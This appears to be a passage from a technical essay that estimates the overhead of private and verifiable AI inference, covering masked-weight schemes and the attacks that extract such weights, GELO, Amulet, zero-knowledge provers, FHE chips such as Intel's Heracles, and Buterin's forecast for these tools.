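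When the request arrives, the client sends *x* − *r* = (−3, −1). The provider computes 2 × (−3) + 3 × (−1) = −9 and adds its 50 to get 41. The client already has 80. The two shares add up to 121, or 20 modulo 101, which is the correct answer, but neither party knows it. Apart from adding the 50, the provider computes only an ordinary matrix product during the request.

The difficult work happens beforehand, when the parties compute the weighted sum of *r* without the client learning the weights or the provider learning *r*. They can use FHE for this, but they need a new mask for every request. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* describes Otak, a 2020 system that runs a small program on trusted chips for the preprocessing only and spreads the trust over chips from different makers. Its processor and network costs were 5.4 to 385 times lower than those of earlier two-party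 systems.

The non-linear functions still require a separate protocol, in which the two parties exchange messages at every layer. The whole computation therefore remains slow, as with the two-party system SIGMA. In many such systems, a client who doesn't follow the protocol may be able to extract the weights.

### Cheap masks and the attacks on them

A company could avoid these messages by relying on a trusted execution environment in the user's device. The device's ordinary GPU multiplies by masked weights, and the trusted environment removes the masks from the results and computes the non-linear functions.

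Masking the weights by adding a random number to each one saves the chip no work, as *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. If *R* is the matrix of random numbers, the GPU returns *X*(*W* + *R*), and the chip has to compute *XR* to correct the result, which takes as much work as computing *XW*. Designers have therefore used masks that take little computation to remove. They shuffle or rescale the columns of the weight matrix, change a small fraction of its entries, or add a low-rank matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices.

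Zhou and colleagues show that these masks leave the directions of the columns largely exposed. For example, multiplying the first column of the matrix [[2, 3], [5, 7]] by 4 and the second by 2, then swapping them, gives the columns (6, 14) and (8, 20), which still point in the same directions as (3, 7) and (2, 5). Most companies start from a public model and fine-tune it, which changes the weights only slightly, so the public model has columns close to the original ones. An attacker can compare their directions with those of the masked columns to work out where each masked column belongs and roughly how much it was scaled.

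The Collapse attack defeated five published schemes. On average, the copied models were about 90% accurate, compared with 91% for an attacker who had the unmasked weights and 63% for one who could only fine-tune the public model. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights. Collapse needs about 1% as much labelled data as the original training set. It also needs the public starting model, so it would be harder to use against a model with no related public model.

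Changing the masks regularly didn't prevent the attack. Collapse compares four differently masked copies of the same weights to find the low-rank masks and subtract them. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents a query-free attack on ArrowCloak, one of the same schemes. ArrowCloak adds multiples of a single secret list of numbers to all the columns. The attack estimates that list from the exposed weights, removes it, and matches the columns to the public model.

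Other designers mask the input instead, with dense random noise. To save work, the chip can prepare a small set of noise vectors and their products with the weights, and combine them in new ways for each request. But all the combinations lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that recovers such a system's secret shuffles layer by layer, until the attacker has all the weights.

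Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger mask that adds scaled columns to one another and does the same to the rows. It reduced the copied models' accuracy to 62%, about the same as without the masked weights. But they tested it only against the existing version of Collapse, without adapting Collapse to the new mask, and they do not claim that the mask is secure in general.

### GELO

GELO uses a dense, fresh mask for each batch. It protects the user's input and assumes that the weights are public, so it has the same aim as FHE, not obfuscation. Belikov and Fedotov designed it for data centres with a few trusted GPUs and many ordinary ones. The trusted GPU picks a random invertible matrix *A*, mixes the tokens' lists of numbers with it, and sends the mixture to an ordinary GPU, which multiplies it by the weights. If each row of *H* is one token's list, then

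A⁻¹((AH)W) = HW

For example, take

A = [[1, 2], [1, 3]]  H = [[1, 4], [6, 2]]  W = [2, 1]

The ordinary GPU receives *AH* = [[13, 8], [19, 10]] and multiplies each row by the weights 2 and 1, which gives (34, 48). The trusted GPU multiplies this by the inverse of *A*, [[3, −2], [−1, 1]], and gets (102 − 96, −34 + 48) = (6, 14). Applying the weights directly to the original rows gives the same answer, since 2 × 1 + 4 = 6 and 2 × 6 + 2 = 14.

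Many different pairs of *A* and *H* produce the same mixture, so someone who sees only *AH* can't solve for *H*. But a batch with one token has a 1 × 1 matrix *A*, which only rescales that token's list. GELO therefore needs many tokens at once, preferably from several users. It also computes the non-linear functions, the first few layers and the last layer on the trusted GPU.

Belikov and Fedotov tested attacks rather than offering a cryptographic proof of security. They did so because real text produces far more regular numbers than random data does, and an attacker can exploit this regularity. Without strong extra noise, a standard method for separating mixed signals recovered the lists of numbers for some tokens almost exactly from batches of 256 or more. Adding 5% more rows of random numbers, ten times as large as the real ones, stopped this attack.

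Noise of that strength was less effective against a neural network trained to recognise the texts in a batch, which still assigned 39% to 50% of its probability to the right texts, compared with about 6% for guessing. A similar network trained to recover individual tokens did little better than chance against the strongest mixing. But when each batch contained only four texts of 64 tokens and the noise was half as strong, it assigned 41% of its probability to the right tokens. GELO's protection therefore depends heavily on who else is using the service at the time.

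The reported overhead of 20–30% makes GELO look faster than it is, because the baseline also copied data between two GPUs, which took most of the time. For 512 tokens, generating *A*, mixing and unmixing took 2.8 milliseconds, while the multiplication took 0.44. A trusted GPU of the same speed would have finished sooner by doing the multiplication itself. Preparing *A* in advance would not change this, because mixing and unmixing alone took 0.47 milliseconds.

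Larger batches don't solve the problem, because the work of mixing and unmixing grows with the square of the number of tokens. For *n* tokens and a *d* × *d* weight matrix, mixing and unmixing take 2*n*²*d* multiplications, while the layer itself takes *nd*². The two counts are equal when *n* is half of *d*, which is 2,048 tokens for a matrix 4,096 wide.

In a fuller test, CodeLlama-7B processed 3,679 prompt tokens a second without GELO and 669 with it, a 5.5-fold slowdown. The protected version used one trusted GPU and three helpers. Multiplication took less than 2% of the time spent on calls to the helpers. Belikov and Fedotov attribute most of the slowdown to unoptimised data transfer, which better software could reduce.

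### Amulet

Amulet hides the weights from the owner of the device that runs them, which is closer to the aim of obfuscation. It puts dense random matrices on both sides of every weight matrix:

masked input: PXQ₀

masked weights: Q₀⁻¹WQ₁

their product: P(XW)Q₁

The inner masks cancel, leaving the result masked by *P* and *Q*₁. The next layer's masked weights begin with *Q*₁⁻¹, so the GPU can compute that layer directly from the masked result. The linear layers need no extra multiplications, and the trusted chip handles only the input and the final output.

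Applying ReLU to numbers that are still mixed together would give nonsense. Before each ReLU, the GPU therefore multiplies by matrices that the chip prepared earlier, which turn the mixture into a shuffled list of random positive multiples of the true values. For example, 3 and −2, each multiplied by 0.5 and by 4, might appear as 12, −1, 1.5 and −8. ReLU turns these into 12, 0, 1.5 and 0, and further multiplications restore the original masks. This works because multiplying a number by a positive factor before ReLU gives the same result as multiplying by it afterwards. GELU doesn't have this property, so Amulet includes each true value once among decoys and later picks out the right results. Either function takes four extra matrix multiplications.

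Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on the unprotected GPU, and about 2.9 times as long for GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion weights. These times exclude preparing fresh masks, which took 0.72 seconds per run for the smallest GPT-2 model. The chip can prepare masks while the device is idle, but if every generated token needs a new run, a 100-token reply from that model would need 72 seconds of preparation.

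The masked model reveals some information about the weights, although Mao and colleagues present a proof that it reveals none. In an attention layer, the input and output must have the same mask *N*, because the network adds them together. Let *M* be the product of the layer's true value and output weight matrices. An attacker who multiplies the masked versions gets *N*⁻¹*MN*, which has different entries but the same diagonal sum as *M*. With *N* = [[1, 2], [1, 3]] and *M* = [[2, 3], [5, 7]], the result is [[−9, −23], [7, 18]], and both diagonals add up to 9.

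This isn't enough to recover the weights, but it could help an attacker identify the public model the company started from. Zhou and colleagues did not test Amulet or GELO. Collapse relies on columns that stay separate under the mask. Amulet mixes all the columns, so an attack on it would need a different method.

### Checking a masked result

Masking hides data but doesn't show that the GPU multiplied correctly. In the GELO example, suppose the ordinary GPU returns (35, 48) instead of (34, 48). Unmixing then gives (9, 13) instead of (6, 14), and the trusted GPU cannot detect the error. GELO assumes that the ordinary GPU follows the protocol.

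The trusted GPU could also run Freivalds' check, the random test for matrix products. For 512 tokens and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the check takes about 4 million multiplications if the GPU has computed the part that involves the weights in advance, compared with 8.6 billion for the product itself. The check would have to allow for rounding or use integers. Amulet's chip would need to receive the intermediate results to check each layer this way, and Amulet is fast mainly because it avoids those transfers.

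Even with the check, a customer has to trust the chip for both secrecy and correctness, whereas a cryptographic proof removes that requirement. The proof by Tremblay Thibault and colleagues is also small compared with the encrypted data it covers, which can take up 8 megabytes for the input and 4 for the output.

### How much would free linear layers save?

Cryptography slows non-linear steps far more than it slows multiplications. If it slowed every operation equally, removing the time spent on linear layers would make Llama 2 7B about 25 times as fast on the last token of a 1,024-token text, because only 8.4 million of about 211 million operations per layer would remain. The actual gain depends on the share *p* of the running time that the linear layers take. Removing that time makes the whole computation at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. The table applies this formula to timings of existing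 systems.

| System | Share of time in linear layers | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| MOAI (FHE), one layer of Llama-3-8B | About 76% | 4.2 times |
| Themis (FHE), one layer of Llama-3-8B | About 50%, including attention products | 2 times |
| MOAI (FHE), BERT-base | At most 25% | 1.3 times |
| VeriLoRA (zero-knowledge proofs) | At most 61–73% | 2.6–3.7 times |
| Masked weights and a trusted chip, one layer of BERT-base | Under 1% | 1.01 times |

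The VeriLoRA row counts everything except lookups as linear. This overstates the linear part, because the prover would still have to commit to the results of the non-linear steps.

With MOAI's share for Llama-3-8B, TurboFHE's slowdown would fall from about 23,000 times to about 5,500. With VeriLoRA's shares, FlashProve's slowdown would fall from 72 times to between 19 and 28. These gains would be useful, but encrypted inference would still be thousands of times slower than plain inference.

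With masked weights and a trusted chip, the linear layers take almost none of the running time. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, one protected layer of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds with their new mask, of which the GPU's multiplications took about 5. Nearly all the rest went to masking, unmasking and moving data to and from the trusted chip. These systems would gain almost nothing from a faster way to protect the linear layers, but could gain a lot from a way to compute the non-linear functions without leaving the GPU.

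## Would hardware built for finite-field arithmetic close the gap?

Better hardware could plausibly cut the slowdown from proofs to less than tenfold, but only if it speeds up nearly every stage of the prover. Encrypted inference would probably stay hundreds or thousands of times slower than plain inference even on the chips that Intel and others are developing, partly because it has to move so much data. Obfuscation is so slow that no chip could make it practical.

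### The cost of one multiplication

AI chips devote most of their arithmetic circuits to 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers, while proofs and FHE need exact modular arithmetic on numbers 31 to 256 bits long. To multiply two 256-bit numbers, a chip with 32-bit units splits each into eight pieces and multiplies every piece of one by every piece of the other, which takes 64 multiplications. It then reduces the result modulo a prime.

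Most programs do this with Montgomery's method, which avoids division. For example, suppose a chip can multiply only single digits and has to compute 23 × 47 modulo 97. The product, 1,081, takes four multiplications. Adding 7 × 97 gives 1,760, and the chip drops the final zero to get 176. Adding 2 × 97 gives 370, and dropping that zero leaves 37. Dropping two zeros divided the answer by 100, so the program stores all its numbers multiplied by 100 to cancel the division.

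Dropping a digit takes one multiplication to find the right multiple of 97 and two to compute it. With eight pieces, each drop takes nine multiplications, so the reduction takes 72 and the whole modular multiplication takes 136.

A GPU typically needs two instructions for each of these multiplications, one for each half of the 64-bit result, or 272 for one modular multiplication. Xia and colleagues measured a limit of about 9.7 trillion integer instructions a second on one of the A100's two integer pipelines. That allows at most 36 billion modular multiplications a second, while the A100's peak for 16-bit multiplications is about 4,400 times higher. The only reason provers are not 4,400 times slower than plain inference is that sumcheck removes the need for most of the multiplications.

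### Smaller fields

The simplest remedy is a smaller field. Reduction is especially easy in Mersenne-31, the integers modulo 2³¹ − 1. Because 2³¹ leaves a remainder of 1, the prover can split a product into its upper and lower 31 bits and add the two parts. The same method works in decimal modulo 99, where 47 × 68 = 3,196 reduces to 31 + 96 = 127, and then to 1 + 27 = 28.

The choice of prime also depends on the number-theoretic transform (NTT), the finite-field version of the fast Fourier transform. The NTT converts a polynomial's coefficients into its values at many points, so a chip can multiply two polynomials by multiplying their values at each point. Multiplying two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients directly takes 4.3 billion multiplications, but an NTT of that length makes only 16 passes over the data. FHE and many proof systems rely heavily on the NTT.

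A standard NTT works only if its length divides the prime minus one. For Mersenne-31, that number is twice an odd number, so the longest power-of-two length is 2. BabyBear, another 31-bit field, allows lengths up to 2²⁷. Provers that use Mersenne-31 avoid this limit with a transform over the points of a circle. The newsletter zkSecurity reports that a new version of the proof library Plonky3 made these provers about 2.3 times faster with no new hardware.

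The last two columns of the table show how many products of the largest 8-bit or 12-bit integers fit in one sum before it wraps around.

| Field | Modulus | 32-bit multiplications per field multiplication | Longest standard NTT | 8-bit products per sum | 12-bit products per sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mersenne-31 | 2³¹ − 1 | 1 | 2 | 66,572 | 256 |
| BabyBear | 15 × 2²⁷ + 1 | 3 | 2²⁷ | 62,411 | 240 |
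| Goldilocks | 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1 | 4 | 2³² | 572 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| BN254 | A 254-bit prime | 136 | 2²⁸ | No practical limit | No practical limit |

A small field saves less work than the table suggests because each random challenge is typically four field elements long, as in Sable, and multiplying two challenges takes about 16 field multiplications. Those 16 multiplications are still far less work than one multiplication in BN254.

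Binary-field arithmetic is even easier to build in hardware, since addition is a bitwise exclusive-or with no carrying. It suits hashing, but not the sums inside a neural network. In a binary field, 3 + 1 is 2, because binary 11 and 01 differ only in the first digit. A prover would have to prove every carry separately to show that the network computed 4.

Large fields also have a new security problem. The 254-bit field in the table belongs to the elliptic curve BN254, on which DeepProve's commitments rely. The Ethereum Foundation now calls that curve insecure, according to the news article *Buterin* (Halvorsen, 2026). This gives provers a second reason to switch to hash-based commitments, which don't need a curve and work with small fields.

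### A model that fits the field

Most provers rerun the network in field arithmetic to produce the witness. If the network's designers choose a number format that fits the field, the ordinary inference run can produce much of the witness.

Suppose all weights and inputs are 8-bit integers between −127 and 127. A sum of 4,096 products then has a magnitude of at most 4,096 × 127² = 66,064,384. This is less than half of 2³¹ − 1, or about 1.07 billion, so the sum cannot wrap around modulo 2³¹ − 1. Even the widest layer of Llama 2 7B, which adds up 11,008 products, stays well below that limit. AI chips add up 8-bit products in 32-bit registers, which also hold these sums exactly. The matrix results used to compute the customer's answer are therefore the same as those in the proof.

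At 12 bits, the precision that closely preserved the output of small language models, only 256 products are sure to fit in a Mersenne-31 sum. The provider could calculate a tighter limit on the sum from the actual weights. With weights of 5 and −3 and inputs up to 127, for example, the sum can't exceed 8 × 127 = 1,016. But if the weights are secret, the provider would have to prove the limit too. Goldilocks avoids the problem but takes more work per multiplication.

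An integer model would also solve FlashProve's problem of proving one version of a model and serving another. The time saved would depend on the prover. Building the witness took 44% of zkLLM's time for 2,048 tokens, so removing that step would make zkLLM at most 1.8 times as fast. For DeepProve on an ordinary processor, the limit is about three times as fast.

Accuracy is the main uncertainty, as Lim and Yong's first attempt with TinyLlama showed. Xia and colleagues also consider it an open question whether such formats are accurate enough for training. The non-linear steps would still need lookups in any format.

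### What limits a prover on a GPU

A chip designer needs to know what limits the prover's speed. Xia and colleagues timed the seven basic operations, or kernels, that provers use most and compared each with the A100's measured limits. In the table, "curve sums" are the weighted sums of elliptic-curve points used in some commitments.

| Kernel | Main limit on an A100 | Share of memory bandwidth used |
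|---|---|---|
| Curve sums | Each step of the long multiplications waits for the one before | 15–23% |
| NTT | Scattered memory access and too few active threads | 26–39% |
| Sumcheck | Rate of integer instructions | 31–59% |
| Lookups | Threads waiting for one another, and instruction rate | 1–5% |
| Hashing | Instruction rate | 12% for the hash function BLAKE3 |
| Error-correcting codes | Memory bandwidth | 74–76% |
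| Separate field multiplications | Memory bandwidth | 88–100% |

Memory limits the separate multiplications, even though a 254-bit product takes a lot of arithmetic, because each one reads two 32-byte numbers and writes a third. At the A100's measured 1.36 trillion bytes a second, that allows about 14 billion multiplications a second, fewer than the 36 billion the arithmetic units could do. Faster multipliers would therefore speed up this kernel only if the chip also reused numbers before sending them back to memory. Multiplying in a 31-bit field moves an eighth as much data.

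The results contradict the general assumption that memory bandwidth limits sumcheck, and one study's claim that the GPU's integer units make NTTs slow. The NTT inside the error-correcting code used about 75% of the bandwidth on the same card, so arranging the data better might make the ordinary NTT two to three times faster without a new chip.

A chip with more integer units would speed up sumcheck, and one with more bandwidth would speed up the codes, but neither would much speed up lookups, which take 27–39% of the time in VeriLoRA.

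### Using AI chips for field arithmetic

An H100's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small numbers in bulk, do most of the work of running a model. A prover can use them for large numbers by splitting the numbers into digits. Take the sum 12 × 34 + 56 × 78. The tens digits are (1, 5) and (3, 7), and the units digits are (2, 6) and (4, 8). Four weighted sums of single digits are enough:

Tens by tens: 1 × 3 + 5 × 7 = 38

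Tens by units: 1 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 44

Units by tens: 2 × 3 + 6 × 7 = 48

Units by units: 2 × 4 + 6 × 8 = 56

Total: 38 × 100 + (44 + 48) × 10 + 56 = 4,776

The prover reduces the total modulo the prime once, at the end, instead of after every product. Small fields suit tensor cores far better than large ones because, with 8-bit digits, a 31-bit number has four digits and requires 16 such sums, while a 256-bit number has 32 digits and requires 1,024.

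The method helps only when the prover has many products to add up, so designers have to rewrite the proof's operations as matrix products. TensorZKP, a 2026 system that Xia and colleagues review, does this for sumcheck and for error-correcting codes. Its developers report that it runs 36 times faster than a prover that uses only the GPU's ordinary units. MORPH does something similar on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It runs the NTT up to ten times as fast as an earlier GPU system and computes curve sums at about the same speed.

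AI providers already own such chips, so this approach doesn't require new ones to be made. But neither team tested its system on a neural network. If TensorZKP's gain carried over in full to FlashProve, the slowdown would fall from 72 times to 2 times. The actual gain would be smaller, because lookups are not matrix products and the weights still have to be loaded from the host's memory.

### Dedicated chips for proofs

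Custom chips can do better on a single kernel, but the whole proof speeds up much less. If a kernel takes a share *p* of the running time and a chip makes it *s* times as fast, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Three designs that Xia and colleagues list show the effect. Their baselines differ, so the rows don't rank them.

| Design | Hardware | Speed-up of the kernel | Speed-up of the whole proof |
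|---|---|---|---|
| Chimera | GPU and processor | 8 times for sumcheck | 1.3–1.6 times |
| Hirner and colleagues | FPGA, a chip with rewirable circuits | Up to 264 times for the commitment | 3.9 times |
| PipeZK | Custom chip | Up to 198 times for the NTT and 78 for curve sums | 5–10 times |

Sumcheck took about 24% to 45% of the proving time before Chimera sped it up, according to the formula. Reducing that time to zero would have made proving at most 1.8 times as fast. Once Chimera had sped up sumcheck, the commitment became the slowest part.

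FlashProve's prover would have to run 7.2 times as fast to bring the slowdown below ten times. A chip 100 times as fast as an H100 could achieve this if it handled the work that takes up at least 87% of the prover's current running time. If it handled only half, the slowdown would still be about 36 times.

Some designs cover nearly the whole prover. UniZK, for hash-based proofs, reportedly runs 46 times as fast as a GPU on average, and NoCap 586 times as fast as a 32-core processor. But these results are for general-purpose proofs, which have a different mix of kernels from neural-network proofs. Of the 20 accelerators Xia and colleagues reviewed, only BatchZK, ZK-Flex and LegoZK were tested on machine learning. All three tests used image networks, and LegoZK's results came from a simulated chip.

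Much of the published hardware would speed up the wrong operations for proving large language models. Nine of the 20 designs mainly accelerate the NTT or curve sums, while most provers for these models rely on sumcheck and lookups. None of the 20 focuses on lookups for non-linear functions or reuses the commitment to fixed weights across requests, and only one speeds up witness generation.

Proof systems also change faster than chips. Within a few years, developers have moved from elliptic curves to hashes and from 256-bit to 31-bit fields, so a chip built for one kind of proof could be obsolete before it ships. Programmable chips are therefore safer, and AI chips are the most widely available programmable chips.

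Hardware could also help providers that commit to intermediate values and prove only a sample, as Lim and Yong propose. Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that commits to the values between a model's blocks and takes 11–36% longer than training without commitments. For a 14-billion-weight model, it stores 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training samples, and it checks the selected parts in trusted hardware instead of proving them. Network cards could compute the hashes for the commitments as data passes between GPUs, but Xia and colleagues know of no published design that does so.

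### Dedicated chips for encrypted computation

FHE needs somewhat simpler arithmetic than a 256-bit field. The modulus is over 1,000 bits long, but programs build it as a product of many small primes and store each number as its remainders after division by those primes. With the primes 7 and 11, the number 38 becomes (3, 5). Doubling both remainders gives (6, 10), which represents 76. Additions and multiplications use each remainder separately, so a chip can process thousands of them in parallel with small multipliers.

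Intel's Heracles is the most prominent chip of this kind. Intel developed it over five years under DPRIVE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and showed it at a chip conference in early 2026. The design places memory close to the arithmetic units, according to Intel's *Encrypted Computing*. Privacy Guides' *Intel’s Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026) reports that Heracles ran seven basic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as an Intel Xeon server processor.

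The Stack, a technology news site, rounds this to about 5,000 times, near the top of the range. Intel's live demonstration was at the bottom, with a speed-up of about 1,070 times. It checked an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds, compared with 15 milliseconds on the Xeon, according to daily.dev. At those speeds, checking 100 million ballots would take 23 minutes instead of 17 days.

These figures compare Heracles with a CPU, but the fastest encrypted language models already run on GPUs. In De Castro and colleagues' test, a GPU was over 200 times faster than a CPU. If the CPUs in the two comparisons were similar, Heracles would be roughly 5 to 28 times faster than a GPU. That speedup would reduce TurboFHE's slowdown from about 23,000 times to between 800 and 4,300 times. These estimates may be optimistic, because GPU software has improved since De Castro's test and the Heracles figures are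 for single operations and a ballot check, not a neural network.

Customers cannot buy Intel's Heracles chip. Intel has announced no commercial plans for it, and Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls it a proof of concept. Several smaller companies hope to sell FHE chips, including Niobium Microsystems, which has a $6.9 million deal to have its design made on Samsung's 8-nanometre process. Optalysys is trying to speed up FHE calculations with light.

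Academic papers report larger gains, but often from simulations. *WHET* (2026), for example, used a simulator to estimate its chip's speed and a predictive model of a 7-nanometre process to estimate the chip's size, about 190 square millimetres.

In simulation, SHARP, a hardware design for homomorphic encryption, classifies an encrypted image with the small network ResNet-20 in 99 milliseconds. The network needs about 41 million multiplications per image, which an A100 at half its peak speed would finish in about half a microsecond when processing many images, so SHARP is almost 200,000 times slower. *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states that the latest designs, including SHARP, come within a factor of three of plain processing speed, but that comparison must use a much slower plain computer.

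A faster NTT alone wouldn't narrow the gap much. *Hermes* (2026) presents an NTT design with up to 13.6 times the throughput of the best GPU version. If the NTT took half of the running time, that speedup would make the whole computation about 1.9 times as fast.

A faster Fourier transform algorithm would help even less at practical sizes. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that a transform of length *n* takes about *n*√(log *n*) operations in a standard theoretical model, instead of the usual *n* log *n*. The proof doesn't establish whether a practical version exists for finite fields. At a length of 65,536, the logarithm is 16 and its square root is 4, so the new method would save at most a factor of about four if its constant factor were no larger than the old one. A larger constant could easily cancel the gain. The NTT on an A100 is also limited mostly by memory access, which fewer multiplications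 wouldn't fix.

### Supplying the chip with data

As chips compute faster, their overall speed depends more on how quickly data reaches them. Encryption turns a 3-kilobyte image into a ciphertext of about 16 megabytes, according to Chen and colleagues, and ResNet-20 needs more than 5 gigabytes of evaluation keys. Chip designers usually assume that all this data sits in fast memory next to the chip and that the chip can fetch it in advance. A cloud provider with many customers can't rely on either assumption, because each customer has different keys.

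Chen and colleagues simulated SHARP fetching each evaluation key from outside the chip every time it uses one. They tested four kinds of storage with two programs, ResNet-20 and one that trains a logistic regression classifier of handwritten digits.

| Where the keys are | Bandwidth per second | ResNet-20 | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast memory beside the chip | 1 TiB | 2.6 times slower | 5.5 times slower |
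| Ordinary server memory | 358 GiB | 5.6 times slower | 13 times slower |
| Local disk | 64 GiB | 27 times slower | 71 times slower |
| Disk across a network | 12.5 GiB | 132 times slower | 357 times slower |

The 357-fold slowdown is a worst case, but it would erase the chip's advantage over a GPU. One round of logistic regression takes SHARP 2.5 milliseconds under ideal conditions and an A100 220 milliseconds. With its keys on a networked disk, SHARP would need about 890 milliseconds, four times as long as the A100 with its keys in memory. Slow storage makes GPUs at most 22 times slower, because they process less data per clock cycle, an average of 101 bytes compared with SHARP's 3,381.

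Adding chips doesn't necessarily help either. When Chen and colleagues simulated 32 SHARP chips that kept their keys in fast memory and communicated over Ethernet, the programs ran six times slower than on a single chip.

Running a language model uses the same keys many times, so a provider could load one customer's keys once per request. Loading 50 gigabytes from the networked disk would take about four seconds, which is little compared with TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds. If a new chip cut the computation to one second, loading the keys would take longer than the computation itself.

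The model's weights are a bigger obstacle. Even in Cerium's compressed form, Llama-3-8B takes up 982 gigabytes. At 64 GiB a second, reading it once takes about 14 seconds, however fast the chip computes. That is around 3,500 times as long as a busy H100 takes to process the unencrypted prompt. The weights are the same for every customer, so a provider could read them once for several requests, if the chip had enough memory for all their ciphertexts and keys. The provider could also compute the expanded weights on the chip, as Themis does on a GPU. Either solution would probably help encrypted language models more than another tenfold increase in arithmetic speed.

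### Buterin's forecast

In September 2026 Buterin estimated a 60% chance that all three tools will eventually need less than ten times the computing resources of plain computation, and a 33% chance that the overhead will nearly vanish.

The case for closing the gap is strongest for proofs. Their slowdown is within a factor of about seven of the tenfold mark, even when compared with a busy server, and nothing known rules out a much lower figure. Models designed to suit finite-field arithmetic and provers that run on tensor cores would each remove part of the remaining slowdown, although attention will still make long texts harder to prove.

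FHE would have to improve by a factor of more than 2,000. That is hard to achieve with chips alone because ciphertexts are hundreds of times larger than the data they hold, so most of the gain would have to come from new encryption schemes or more compact ways to store the weights.

The 60% is for all three tools together, so Buterin must consider obfuscation at least that likely to succeed. Yet in the July essay on Diamond iO, Buterin calls the scheme "still infeasible today", and says only that it may be a few optimisations away from "a few use cases". Faster chips could not realistically bring a scheme that needs more than 10²⁴ seconds down to a tenfold slowdown. That would take a different construction, and local mixing is the main candidate. According to Buterin's August essay, its designers hope AI can compress into a few years the kind of attacks and repairs that took three decades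 to make hash functions trustworthy. Even if that works, the obfuscated circuit would have many more gates than the original, and chips would have to evaluate them bit by bit instead of using their fast multipliers.

A 60% chance therefore seems too high for the three tools together, though not for proofs alone. The forecast also has no deadline, so slow progress over the next few years wouldn't show it was wrong.
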